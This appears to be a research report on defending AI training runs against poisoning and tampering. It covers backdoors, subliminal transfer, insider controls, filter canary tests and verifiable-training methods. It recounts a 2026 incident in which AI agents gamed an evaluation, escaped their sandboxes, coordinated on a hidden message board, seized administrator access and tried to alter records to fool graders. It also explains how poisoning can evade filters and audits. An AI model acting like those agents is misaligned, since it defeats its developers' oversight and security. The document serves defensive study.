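The origin of synthetic data can matter even when the data looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those sequences. The numbers had no apparent connection to animals, but the second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

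The effect depends on the two models sharing a base model, so Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record which model generated each example and to be especially careful with data written by the model they are training. They worry that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successor this way. Neither a human reviewer nor a content filter would detect anything wrong with the examples.

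To judge whether this kind of transfer is likely, a developer needs the full ancestry of both the model that wrote the data and the model that learns from it. The generating model's name is not enough, because two models with different names can share a base. For example, Instella-MoE learned from answers written by two Qwen models, but its developers trained it from scratch, so transfer is unlikely. A company that fine-tuned a Qwen model on the same answers would have more reason for concern.

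Developers also use models to rewrite web pages as cleaner text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed artificial-looking poison, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. A rewritten passage has no web address of its own, so unless the developer records which page it came from, a later search for a poisoned site will find the original page but miss the rewritten copies.

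### Cost, secrecy and copyright

A rough calculation suggests that basic records would take little storage, even for trillions of tokens. Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens of general text would amount to about 7 billion documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. A digest, a time and a web address take up around 140 bytes per document, so the records would fill about one terabyte, compared with nearly 30 for the text itself. Recording the order in which the model trained on the documents would add even less.

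Other requirements are more demanding. A developer has to store a fixed copy of each dataset and make every filter preserve the document identifiers. Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage problems if developers also save the weights, calculations and data from every step of training. Cost is a strong objection to keeping such a complete record, but a weak one to keeping an address and a digest for each document.

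Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a developer's choice of data is commercially valuable and competitors could learn from a detailed list. A developer could keep the list private and show it only to an assessor. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed claims that confirm one fact about the data, such as the absence of a particular dataset, without revealing the rest. Companies do not yet have a shared system for exchanging such claims.

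Publishing digests in place of the documents would not fully hide which documents were used, because anyone with a copy of a public web page can compute its digest and look for it in the list. Publishing a single digest of the whole list is safer. Outsiders then learn nothing about individual pages, and the developer cannot change the list later without an assessor noticing.

Copyright is the hardest objection to answer. A precise list of sources could help authors and publishers sue, and some data licences forbid disclosure. Good records can help a developer prove that it had permission to use licensed data, an argument Jewitt and colleagues make about open licences. This argument does not apply to text that a developer scraped without permission, where the same records might help the copyright holder.

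Developers are therefore unlikely to solve this problem voluntarily. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a checklist for these summaries, which covers whether they name the large public datasets, give their versions and state when collection began and ended. A provider may answer that the dates are "not known". A customer could find out from a summary that a model used a compromised dataset, but not whether the model had learned from the poisoned pages. Investigators would need the private records to establish that.

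### Using the records after an attack

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus report that nobody could automate the search for those models because no software linked them to the dataset. A developer who discovers poisoned data also has to find the models trained on it, although the LAION-5B case was not a training injection attack.

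Suppose a developer learns in October that an attacker took over a website in March and filled it with 300 poisoned pages. The developer downloaded the site in January and again in June, and now has four models to check.

| Model | Connection to the website | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on the January copy | Keep it |
| B | Trained on the June copy | Return to a checkpoint from before it read the pages, and continue without them |
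| C | Fine-tuned from B | Repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired B |
| D | Trained from scratch on other data, including examples written by B | Remove those examples, test the model and retrain if necessary |

The developer can rule out model A from the download times. If it had recorded only the website's address, A and B would look equally suspect, and it might retrain both. If it had recorded only datasets and base models, it could miss D, which was never trained on the website's pages. Without a record of the order of B's training data, it could not tell which of B's checkpoints came before the first poisoned page, and would have to restart the run.

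A model trained on poisoned pages does not necessarily have a backdoor. The filters might have removed most of the pages, and the remainder might be too few to have an effect. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few. The records would show how many of the 300 pages were used to train each model, which would help the developer decide which models to withdraw first. The pages may also reveal the trigger, which testers could then try on every suspect model. A clean result would be reassuring, but the attacker might have planted a second trigger that the testers missed.

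Sometimes an investigation starts with a model's strange behaviour instead of a known source. The developer can test the model's saved checkpoints in sequence to find the first one that shows the behaviour. The training data used between that checkpoint and the previous one is the obvious place to start looking, although earlier data may have contributed. Banerjee and Aarne consider finding the examples behind a known behaviour easier than searching for unknown poison, but they still list it as an unsolved problem.

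An insider who poisoned the data could also try to delete the evidence. Developers should therefore store these records where the people who edit the datasets cannot change them.

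## Who can change a training run, and how can that be restricted?

Anyone who can write to a developer's datasets, filters, labels, reward models, training code, configuration or checkpoints can change what its models learn. Ordinary security controls can restrict that access, but developers have published much more about preventing theft of their models than about preventing changes to them. AI agents can also gain such access. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

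### What write access allows

Stealing a model's weights and tampering with its training require different permissions. A thief has to read the weights and move them out of the company. Someone who tampers with training has to write to a file but doesn't need to move any data out. Limits on outgoing data, a common defence against theft, therefore do little to stop training injection.

The table lists each thing an insider could alter and the control that adds the most protection to it, although most of the controls protect several of these things.

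| What an insider could alter | Example of a harmful change | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reversing the preferred answer in a set of comparisons | Least privilege |
| Datasets | Replacing a file after it has passed its checks | Write-once storage |
| Training code | Changing how the run calculates rewards | Separation of duties |
| Reward models | Swapping in a scorer that favours one company's products | Separated environments |
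| Configuration | Pointing the run at a different dataset | Tamper-evident logs |
| Checkpoints | Replacing the saved weights with a poisoned copy | Multi-party authorization |
| Filters | Loosening a filter so that it admits poisoned text | Known test samples |

### How the controls work

Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need. A labeller needs to see their assigned items and submit a judgement on each, but does not need to edit anyone else's judgements. With this limit, an intruder with one stolen labeller account could not reverse 200 preferred answers from across the dataset in a night. OWASP also recommends watching for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. Unusual hours are a weaker signal for labelling, because labellers often work in many time zones.

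Write-once storage lets people add files but not change or delete them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for datasets, along with regularly recalculating the digests and keeping extra copies in separate locations. An engineer who needs to correct a dataset saves a new version, and the old one stays available to investigators. But developers sometimes have to delete data, for instance when it turns out to contain illegal images. They need a procedure for these exceptions, and an insider could try to misuse it.

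Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For training code, one person writes a change, another reviews it and a third deploys it. The deployment step is easy to neglect, but if engineers can start an important run from their own copy of the code, they can bypass the review.

Separating environments keeps people and programs in one area from reaching another. OWASP suggests separate areas for outside data, data engineering, application development and training, each with its own access rules. It points out that AI development environments contain real data, whereas software developers usually work with fake data and the sensitive data is in the finished product. A reward model should have its own area too, so that a training run can send it an answer and receive a score but cannot alter it.

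A training run's configuration specifies its datasets, starting checkpoint and reward model. Engineers change these settings constantly during experiments, so requiring approval for every edit would be slow. Recording the edits in a tamper-evident log is faster. Each entry contains a digest computed from the new record and the previous entry's digest. If someone later edits an old record, its digest no longer matches the one used in the next entry. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain, so the developer should regularly copy the latest digest to a system run by other people. Because the log reveals harmful edits without preventing them, the developer might still require approval for the configuration of its final, most expensive run.

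Multi-party authorization suits checkpoints because developers promote them to the next stage fairly rarely. Approvers should sign off on a checkpoint's digest, not its file name, and the next stage should load only a checkpoint that matches that digest. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same rule before a model goes into production, with an independent check that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. They also recommend logging who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave.

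Even honest reviewers can approve a compromised model. In an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee guesses that the easiest way to get such a model adopted inside a company would be to make it more capable and persuade colleagues to choose it for that reason. Reviewers who saw only test scores would have good reason to approve it. To catch the problem, they would also need the records of the model's data and training code.

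### Why filters need their own protection

Banerjee and Aarne treat the filters that remove poisoned text as a target for attackers. Filters are an exception to the distinction between theft and tampering, because just reading a filter can help an attacker tamper with training. In their opening scenario, spies steal engineers' credentials, work out what the filters let through, and plant that kind of text in public code repositories, without having to alter any files inside the company.

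An insider could swap a finished filter for a weaker one or tamper with it while colleagues are still developing it. Many filters are trained models, so poisoning their training data can make them miss the text the attacker plans to plant later.

A small drop in the filter's accuracy greatly reduces the number of documents an attacker has to plant. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to reach the model. If the filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to plant about 250,000. If tampering reduces the catch rate to 99%, the attacker needs only 25,000. Banerjee and Aarne make the same calculation in tokens for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, and even the larger amount is only 0.00029% of its training text. These totals assume that the attack needs 250 documents, but the tenfold difference would hold for any number.

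Their proposed check is canary testing, in which the developer plants known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. The test needs enough samples to reveal a weakened filter. A filter weakened to a 99% catch rate would still catch all 100 samples in a set about 37% of the time, so a test of that size would often miss the change. With 1,000 samples, a working filter would miss about one and the weakened filter about ten.

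An insider who knows the samples used in canary testing can make sure the altered filter still catches them, so a separate team should hold the samples and replace them often. Even then, the test would probably miss a filter altered to admit only documents with one particular trigger. The developer must also remove any samples that get through, or the test itself will poison the model.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest having different teams work on different filters, such as one for spam and another for hidden messages, to keep any one employee from learning the whole system. They concede that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few researchers who still see everything. Those researchers would be the most valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service.

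### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and that online claims, including one that more than 8,000 chips were disrupted, were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing them of tampering with code.

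This looks like sabotage rather than an attempt to plant a hidden behaviour, which ByteDance did not allege. Its public statement gave few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell which controls were missing. But the case shows that a junior employee's ordinary access can be enough to disrupt colleagues' training runs. Defences against theft would not have helped, because the intern did not need to take anything. Allowing only a run's owners and an approved reviewer to change its code would have made the interference harder.

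### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The OpenAI case began when agents cheated on a test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped their isolated environments, shared discoveries through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions.

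On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In one evaluation, an agent replaced the connections other agents were using to reach a test challenge with ones it controlled. The independent evaluator METR (2026) focused its investigation on July 7 to 13, so the account of July 19 comes mainly from OpenAI.

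That account does not describe any change to a dataset, reward model or checkpoint. But the cluster supported the virtual computers in which OpenAI's models carry out tasks, and OpenAI uses such computers for training as well as testing. Someone who controlled them might be able to change the outcome of a task, and therefore the reward, without changing the training data.

OpenAI found a small example of this in earlier training. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. According to OpenAI, this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. The agent was trying to score well and probably had no plan to alter its own training, but it still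 learned something its developers had not intended.

#### How the agents got so much access

The agents' message board was on Artifactory, a server that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk by OpenAI. An agent in a training run that started on May 7 found it could write files to the server, and other agents began leaving messages there. A second model, which started training on June 11, could read what the earlier agents had left. One training run could influence another through a service that nobody had treated as a source of training data.

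Read-only access would probably have prevented the first messages, but it would not have been enough for long. By late June the agents had found a flaw that turned read access into administrator access. OpenAI concludes that developers should not assume any single control is fully robust, and should protect each part of a system with several independent controls.

The agents also got the package server to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one, which resembles a checkpoint swap. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the substitute. A system that requested the image by its digest would have rejected the substitute.

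#### Alerts that nobody acted on in time

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the evaluations after rebuilding the server.

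A log or an alert is of limited use unless someone is watching it and has the authority to stop the run. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. By then, the agents had broken out of a container and taken control of the machine running it, created an administrator account and taken over the test connections.

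Some agents also tried to erase or alter records of their work to fool the automated graders. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. This is good evidence for keeping logs out of reach of the systems they record, although the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials suggests that the separation could have failed.

#### What OpenAI changed

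OpenAI removed the package server from these research environments and now requires high-risk model code to run inside isolated virtual machines. Two separate layers of network controls restrict what the code can reach. The company also says it is adding tripwires and using its own models to test its defences continuously.

OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In this monitoring, an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and actions. Staff are called at any hour for the most severe alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

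OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI made it after using its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this behaviour. An agent that behaved differently might be harder to catch.

The company also had trouble finding every copy of the models involved. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint still in use. A complete record of which checkpoints descended from which would have made the search easier.

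### What developers say about protecting training

Developers' published security commitments have mostly concerned theft of model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the purpose was to make the weights harder to steal. The measures included two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The security measures in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focused on weight theft. Two-person approval could prevent someone from swapping a checkpoint if it is required for writing weights as well as reading them.

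OpenAI's plan after the July incident deals with training more directly. Besides monitoring reinforcement learning, OpenAI says it will watch account permissions and network activity across its research environments. It also plans to improve how it filters synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour.

The plan mostly covers AI agents, with little about employees who have legitimate access. OpenAI does not state how many people can edit a training dataset, whether a second person must approve a new reward model, or how it checks that nobody has weakened a filter. It may have such controls and prefer not to describe them to attackers, but customers cannot tell whether it does, even if OpenAI assures them that the weights are protected from theft.

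### Slower research

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their proposed measures would slow work considerably, which discourages companies from adopting them. They call for research into versions that are easier to use. Banerjee had earlier put more emphasis on implementation, arguing that the security measures need little new research but are moderately hard to engineer.

OpenAI's response shows how expensive it can be to add controls late. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that cost came from investigating the incident and retraining models to behave better, so access controls alone would cost less.

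A developer can limit the burden by applying the strictest rules to a few important changes. An engineer testing an idea on a small model could work freely in a separate environment, as long as nothing from it could enter a release without approval. The two-person rule would then apply to the final data mix, filters, reward models and promoted checkpoints. The developer needs to manage the boundary between experiments and releases carefully, because successful experiments often become part of the next major run.

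### AI agents as insiders

AI agents increasingly do the work that requires this access. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025 (cited in Banerjee and Aarne). Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). An agent that edits training code with an engineer's credentials has the engineer's access, and a log may not show whether the agent or the engineer made a change.

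Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably lacked the ability to tamper with a successor's training. The July events undermine that judgement, since agents found previously unknown software flaws, obtained administrator access and reached systems used in research. Nothing indicates that the agents wanted to influence a future model, but a developer cannot base its access rules on what it expects agents to want.

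Each agent should have its own identity, with permissions that cover one task and expire when the task ends. Approvals also need rethinking, because a backdoor in a model could affect both the copy that writes a change and the copy that reviews it. The July agents were also poor judges of who could authorize them. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but a developer cannot count on a reviewing agent to do the same.

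Important changes should therefore require human approval, given through a system that agents cannot write to. People will not be able to read everything that agents produce, which is another reason to limit this rule to a small number of changes. Reviewers who have to approve hundreds of edits a day are likely to stop reading them.

### Executives who can override the rules

Executives are harder to restrict because the people who make and approve changes work for them. Banerjee and Aarne compare the risk to the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen. Several Volkswagen employees worked together to cheat on emissions tests, so requiring two signatures would not have been enough to stop them.

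Removing every override is impractical, since a company may need to act quickly in an emergency. It could instead require any override to leave a permanent record and immediately notify someone the executive cannot dismiss. That person would need enough technical help to understand what had changed.

OpenAI has a board committee that it describes as providing independent oversight of its safety and security practices. The company does not say whether the committee learns when an executive overrides a control on training. An outside assessor with access to the logs could provide a further check, but only if the executive cannot decide which logs the assessor sees.

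## Can a developer prove that a training run was the one it declared?

A developer can prove this for a small model, but there is no public example for a frontier model. In 2026, Gensyn released a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and everything needed to repeat its training exactly, one step at a time. This training method took about five times as long as usual. Trusted hardware adds much less overhead but fails if someone extracts its keys, and a cryptographic proof of one training step can take thousands of times as long as the step itself.

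### Why signed records are not enough

A dishonest executive who controlled the training platform could have it sign a false SLSA or in-toto record, and the signature would still be valid.

Digests do not show that a training run was the one declared, because during training there is no correct digest to compare with. Every step changes the weights, so nobody knows the correct digest after step 40,000 until someone has carried out all the steps up to that point. If an insider adds an undeclared batch of examples to the run, the next checkpoint's digest looks as random as any other.

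An outside party therefore needs another reason to believe the record. It could trust the hardware that produced the record, repeat part of the training, or check a mathematical proof.

### Trusted execution environments and Atlas

A trusted execution environment isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. It also supports remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check which software is running inside:

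1. The processor computes digests of the software as it loads.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so the developer cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the digests and the number with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digests with those of the training software it expects.

Large models train on GPUs, so attesting only the main processor leaves out most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign reports about their own firmware and settings. Software in the processor's protected environment checks a GPU's report before sending that GPU any data over an encrypted link. In a frontier run, this would have to work across thousands of GPUs and the network between them.

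*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines trusted hardware with signed provenance records in a prototype at Intel Labs. The training job runs inside Intel's TDX environment, and a program alongside it hashes every file that goes in or comes out. When the job finishes, the program signs a record of the files, software and hardware with a key created inside the protected environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. The records go into a tamper-evident log, and a verification service checks each file against them before the next stage uses it.

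The team tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The prototype added less than 8% to training time, mainly from generating the records. The team calls these performance tests preliminary. It argues that the prototype is secure but did not test this by attacking it.

The 8% figure is a poor guide to the overhead for a frontier run. The prototype protects work on the CPU. Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU attestation as a remaining challenge and leave training across several machines for future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

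That exclusion matters a lot when the developer itself is under suspicion, because it has physical access to its own servers. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that requires such access. They extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can sign a report about a computation that never took place. The researchers also used stolen keys to bypass Nvidia's GPU protections. Attestation is still useful against remote intruders and most employees, but it provides weak assurance when an executive or a state can send someone into the data centre.

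### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves checkpoints during training and a verifier repeats the training between some of them. They designed it to settle disputes over who owned a model, so forging the record only had to take more work than training the model.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted the idea to show which data produced a model, and called this proof-of-training-data. The proof has to withstand a developer willing to spend more on a false record than it spent on training.

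The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier retrains a segment of the run and calculates an error:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the reported weights at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result. The error is the distance between Ŵᵢ and Wᵢ, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the error exceeds a chosen tolerance, the verifier rejects the record.

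Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues added tests that need less. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the model shows no such advantage on a segment's declared examples at the next checkpoint, the developer probably did not use them in that segment. With a 1% sample of the examples, the new tests take 1.3% of the computation used for training.

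#### Random seeds and data order

Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A dishonest developer could choose starting weights close to those of the finished model, or order the data so that it pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, and ∘ means joining the results. The developer chooses r, a short random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Editing one word in one document changes both completely, so the developer cannot tailor the data to an order it already knows.

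#### Small additions

The researchers tested their methods on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. In one test, they secretly added GitHub code amounting to 5% of one segment's data. The weights moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining exposed the discrepancy.

But 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch small additions or inserted backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its training examples during the run, so the developer cannot hash them in advance.

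### Why repeated runs give different weights

The verifier needs a tolerance because even an honest repeat of a training run rarely produces identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds the 4 away each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

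A verifier that has to accept small differences cannot compare digests. An attacker can also try to keep each change within the tolerance. If training is exactly repeatable, the verifier can reject any mismatch.

Some developers already have a commercial reason to make training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made its computations deterministic from pre-training through inference, with minimal slowdown, which helps with debugging and makes post-training more consistent. This is good evidence that repeatable training is practical for a leading developer, although a result that repeats on one type of machine may still differ on another.

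Other measured overheads are higher. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites matrix multiplication losing about 20% of its speed after developers fixed the order of the sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method from September 2025 that made a model's answers identical across 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. Another team later cut that overhead to about 34%. Those figures are for generating text, but they matter for reinforcement learning because the model trains on answers it generates.

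### OPEN-1B

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeatable training run in which Gensyn trained a model on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. The developers fixed the order of every sum, including those that combine results from different GPUs. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so every type of chip generates the same numbers. The order of the training text also stays the same however many GPUs the run uses.

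The team published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state for each of the 80,957 steps. Someone with a consumer GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor can repeat a step by doing the 48 GPUs' work in sequence, and should get exactly the same result. The team had to restart the run several times and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched.

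Computing the hashes alone added about six seconds to each step, which typically took 28 seconds in the main stage. The team expects to remove most of that delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs. Because of the total overhead, they trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 model, and it scored lower on most benchmarks.

One person cannot repeat the whole run on a single device, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. This works only if they cover every step. The checks also rely on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic, so a fully independent audit would need someone else to write equivalent software.

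### Checking a sample of steps

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested a way to audit outsourced fine-tuning by checking a sample of the training steps. The company doing the training saves occasional checkpoints and seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will choose. For each chosen step, the auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training from there up to that step.

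The researchers planted three faults in a 100-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model: a false report of the loss, a false report of how far the weights moved, and a skipped update. The auditor randomly chose ten steps and stopped at the eighth, where it found the false report about the weights. The researchers caught the other two faults by checking those steps deliberately. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. Repeatable training with these records took 13% to 50% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the text. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the arithmetic repeatable.

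If an auditor chooses s of N steps at random and k of them are bad, the chance of choosing at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Checking 10 of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of choosing a single bad step and a 41% chance if there are ten. Repeating the work from an earlier checkpoint also covers the steps in between, which raises the odds.

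Xia and colleagues also directed more of the checks at steps with unusual reported losses or weight changes. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. They set the number of checks using knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have.

Training injection is hard to catch by sampling steps because one bad step could be enough. In its main stage, OPEN-1B processed about 4.7 million tokens per step. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would take up 9% of that. If they were all in one step, an auditor who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have about a 1% chance of checking it. The later steps would pass, because each correctly continues from the poisoned weights. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents throughout the training data, so packing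 them into one step might work less well.

### How much storage this needs

Banerjee and Aarne had good reason to expect storage problems from keeping a complete record of a training run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so saving the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes.

Repeating a training step requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. The optimizer, which calculates each update, usually keeps two running averages for every parameter. OPEN-1B stores these at 4 bytes each. At the same precision, they would add 8 terabytes to each checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model, for a total of 10 terabytes. The checkpoint also needs the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data, which take up very little space.

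Saving fewer checkpoints reduces the storage but means that the auditor has to repeat more work. The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps.

| Checkpoint saved | Weights only | With optimizer averages | Most steps to repeat when checking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200,000 TB | 1,000,000 TB | 1 |
| Every 100 steps | 2,000 TB | 10,000 TB | 100 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 200 TB | 1,000 TB | 1,000 |

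With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, storage falls from a million terabytes to a thousand, which is realistic for a company training a model this large. Checking one step would take at most 1% of the original run's computation. The developer can still save a digest of the full state after every step, since 100,000 digests of 32 bytes take up about 3 megabytes. These digests would let the auditor find the first step that went wrong, provided the arithmetic was exactly repeatable.

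The auditor would also need hardware with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, and probably access to the developer's own cluster. If the auditor uses that cluster, it has to make sure the developer cannot interfere with the repeated run.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could convince an outsider that a training step was correct without revealing the data or weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the data and weights that the developer cannot later match to different contents. It then expresses the step as a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy them. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

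Recent proofs of training steps have handled models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 249 seconds for one step with a single example on a model of that size. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured 327 seconds for the same software with 2,048 tokens.

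Proving one training step of a model with 7 billion parameters took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as running the step. At that rate, 10,000 steps that take about four minutes to run would take 29 days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. It combines the results into a final proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

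Proofs that cover updates to all of a model's weights have been limited to much smaller networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. The paper's own system can handle a language model with 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds, counting only the operations measured, because it does not prove the training. It proves how a committed checkpoint scores on text that the auditor chooses afterwards, which stops a developer from tailoring the model to the test. But the backdoored models built by Hu and colleagues scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests, so a proven score is little protection against a backdoor.

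Another problem is that developers usually train with floating-point numbers, while these proof systems first convert the model to whole numbers. The proof would describe the actual run only if the developer trained in a compatible format. Many of the systems also rely on elliptic curves. If the reports of new weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography are right and extend to the curves used here, developers would need hash-based proofs instead.

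Xia and colleagues suggest committing to every step and proving only a random sample. This would reduce the computation needed, but it could again miss a single bad step.

### What an outside party would know

An outsider who verified every step would know that the declared starting weights, data, code and settings produced the final weights. That would rule out a checkpoint swapped during the run, an undeclared batch of examples or a secret change to the reward program. The verification would catch tampering even if executives had ordered it, as long as they did not control the verification.

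A proof of the training run would not show that the declared data was harmless. An auditor who knows which documents the model was trained on may still not know what it learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues overstate their case when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". A proof of fine-tuning also leaves the base model's history unverified unless another proof covers it.

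If customers use the model over the internet, the outsider would need a separate check that the developer serves them the verified weights.

Repeating the training also requires the developer to reveal its data, code and weights to the auditor. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. For reinforcement learning, the auditor would also need records of what the model's tools returned during the run, because the result can depend on them. For example, an auditor repeating the OpenAI runs whose agents read messages on the package server would need those messages.

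## What gets through when every record is genuine?

A language model can learn a backdoor from data whose records are all true. Attestation, provenance records and access controls can show that data is authentic and that the right people approved each change, but not that it is harmless. To find out whether data is harmful, a developer has to examine its contents or test the finished model, and current methods for both miss a lot.

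### Public text, dishonest suppliers and authorized insiders

Suppose a website owner publishes pages designed to influence future models. A crawler saves the pages, and a developer records each one's address, download time and digest before training on them. Every entry is correct, and nobody had to break into anything.

A dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one. An authorized insider can submit poisoned examples through the normal process, and a colleague may approve them in good faith. If 250 of 20,000 examples are poisoned, reading 50 at random gives the colleague a 53% chance of seeing no poisoned ones.

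Genuine records still discourage attacks by suppliers and insiders, because the records show who delivered a file or approved a change. They do less to deter an attacker who publishes on the web, since the record may lead only to an anonymously registered domain name.

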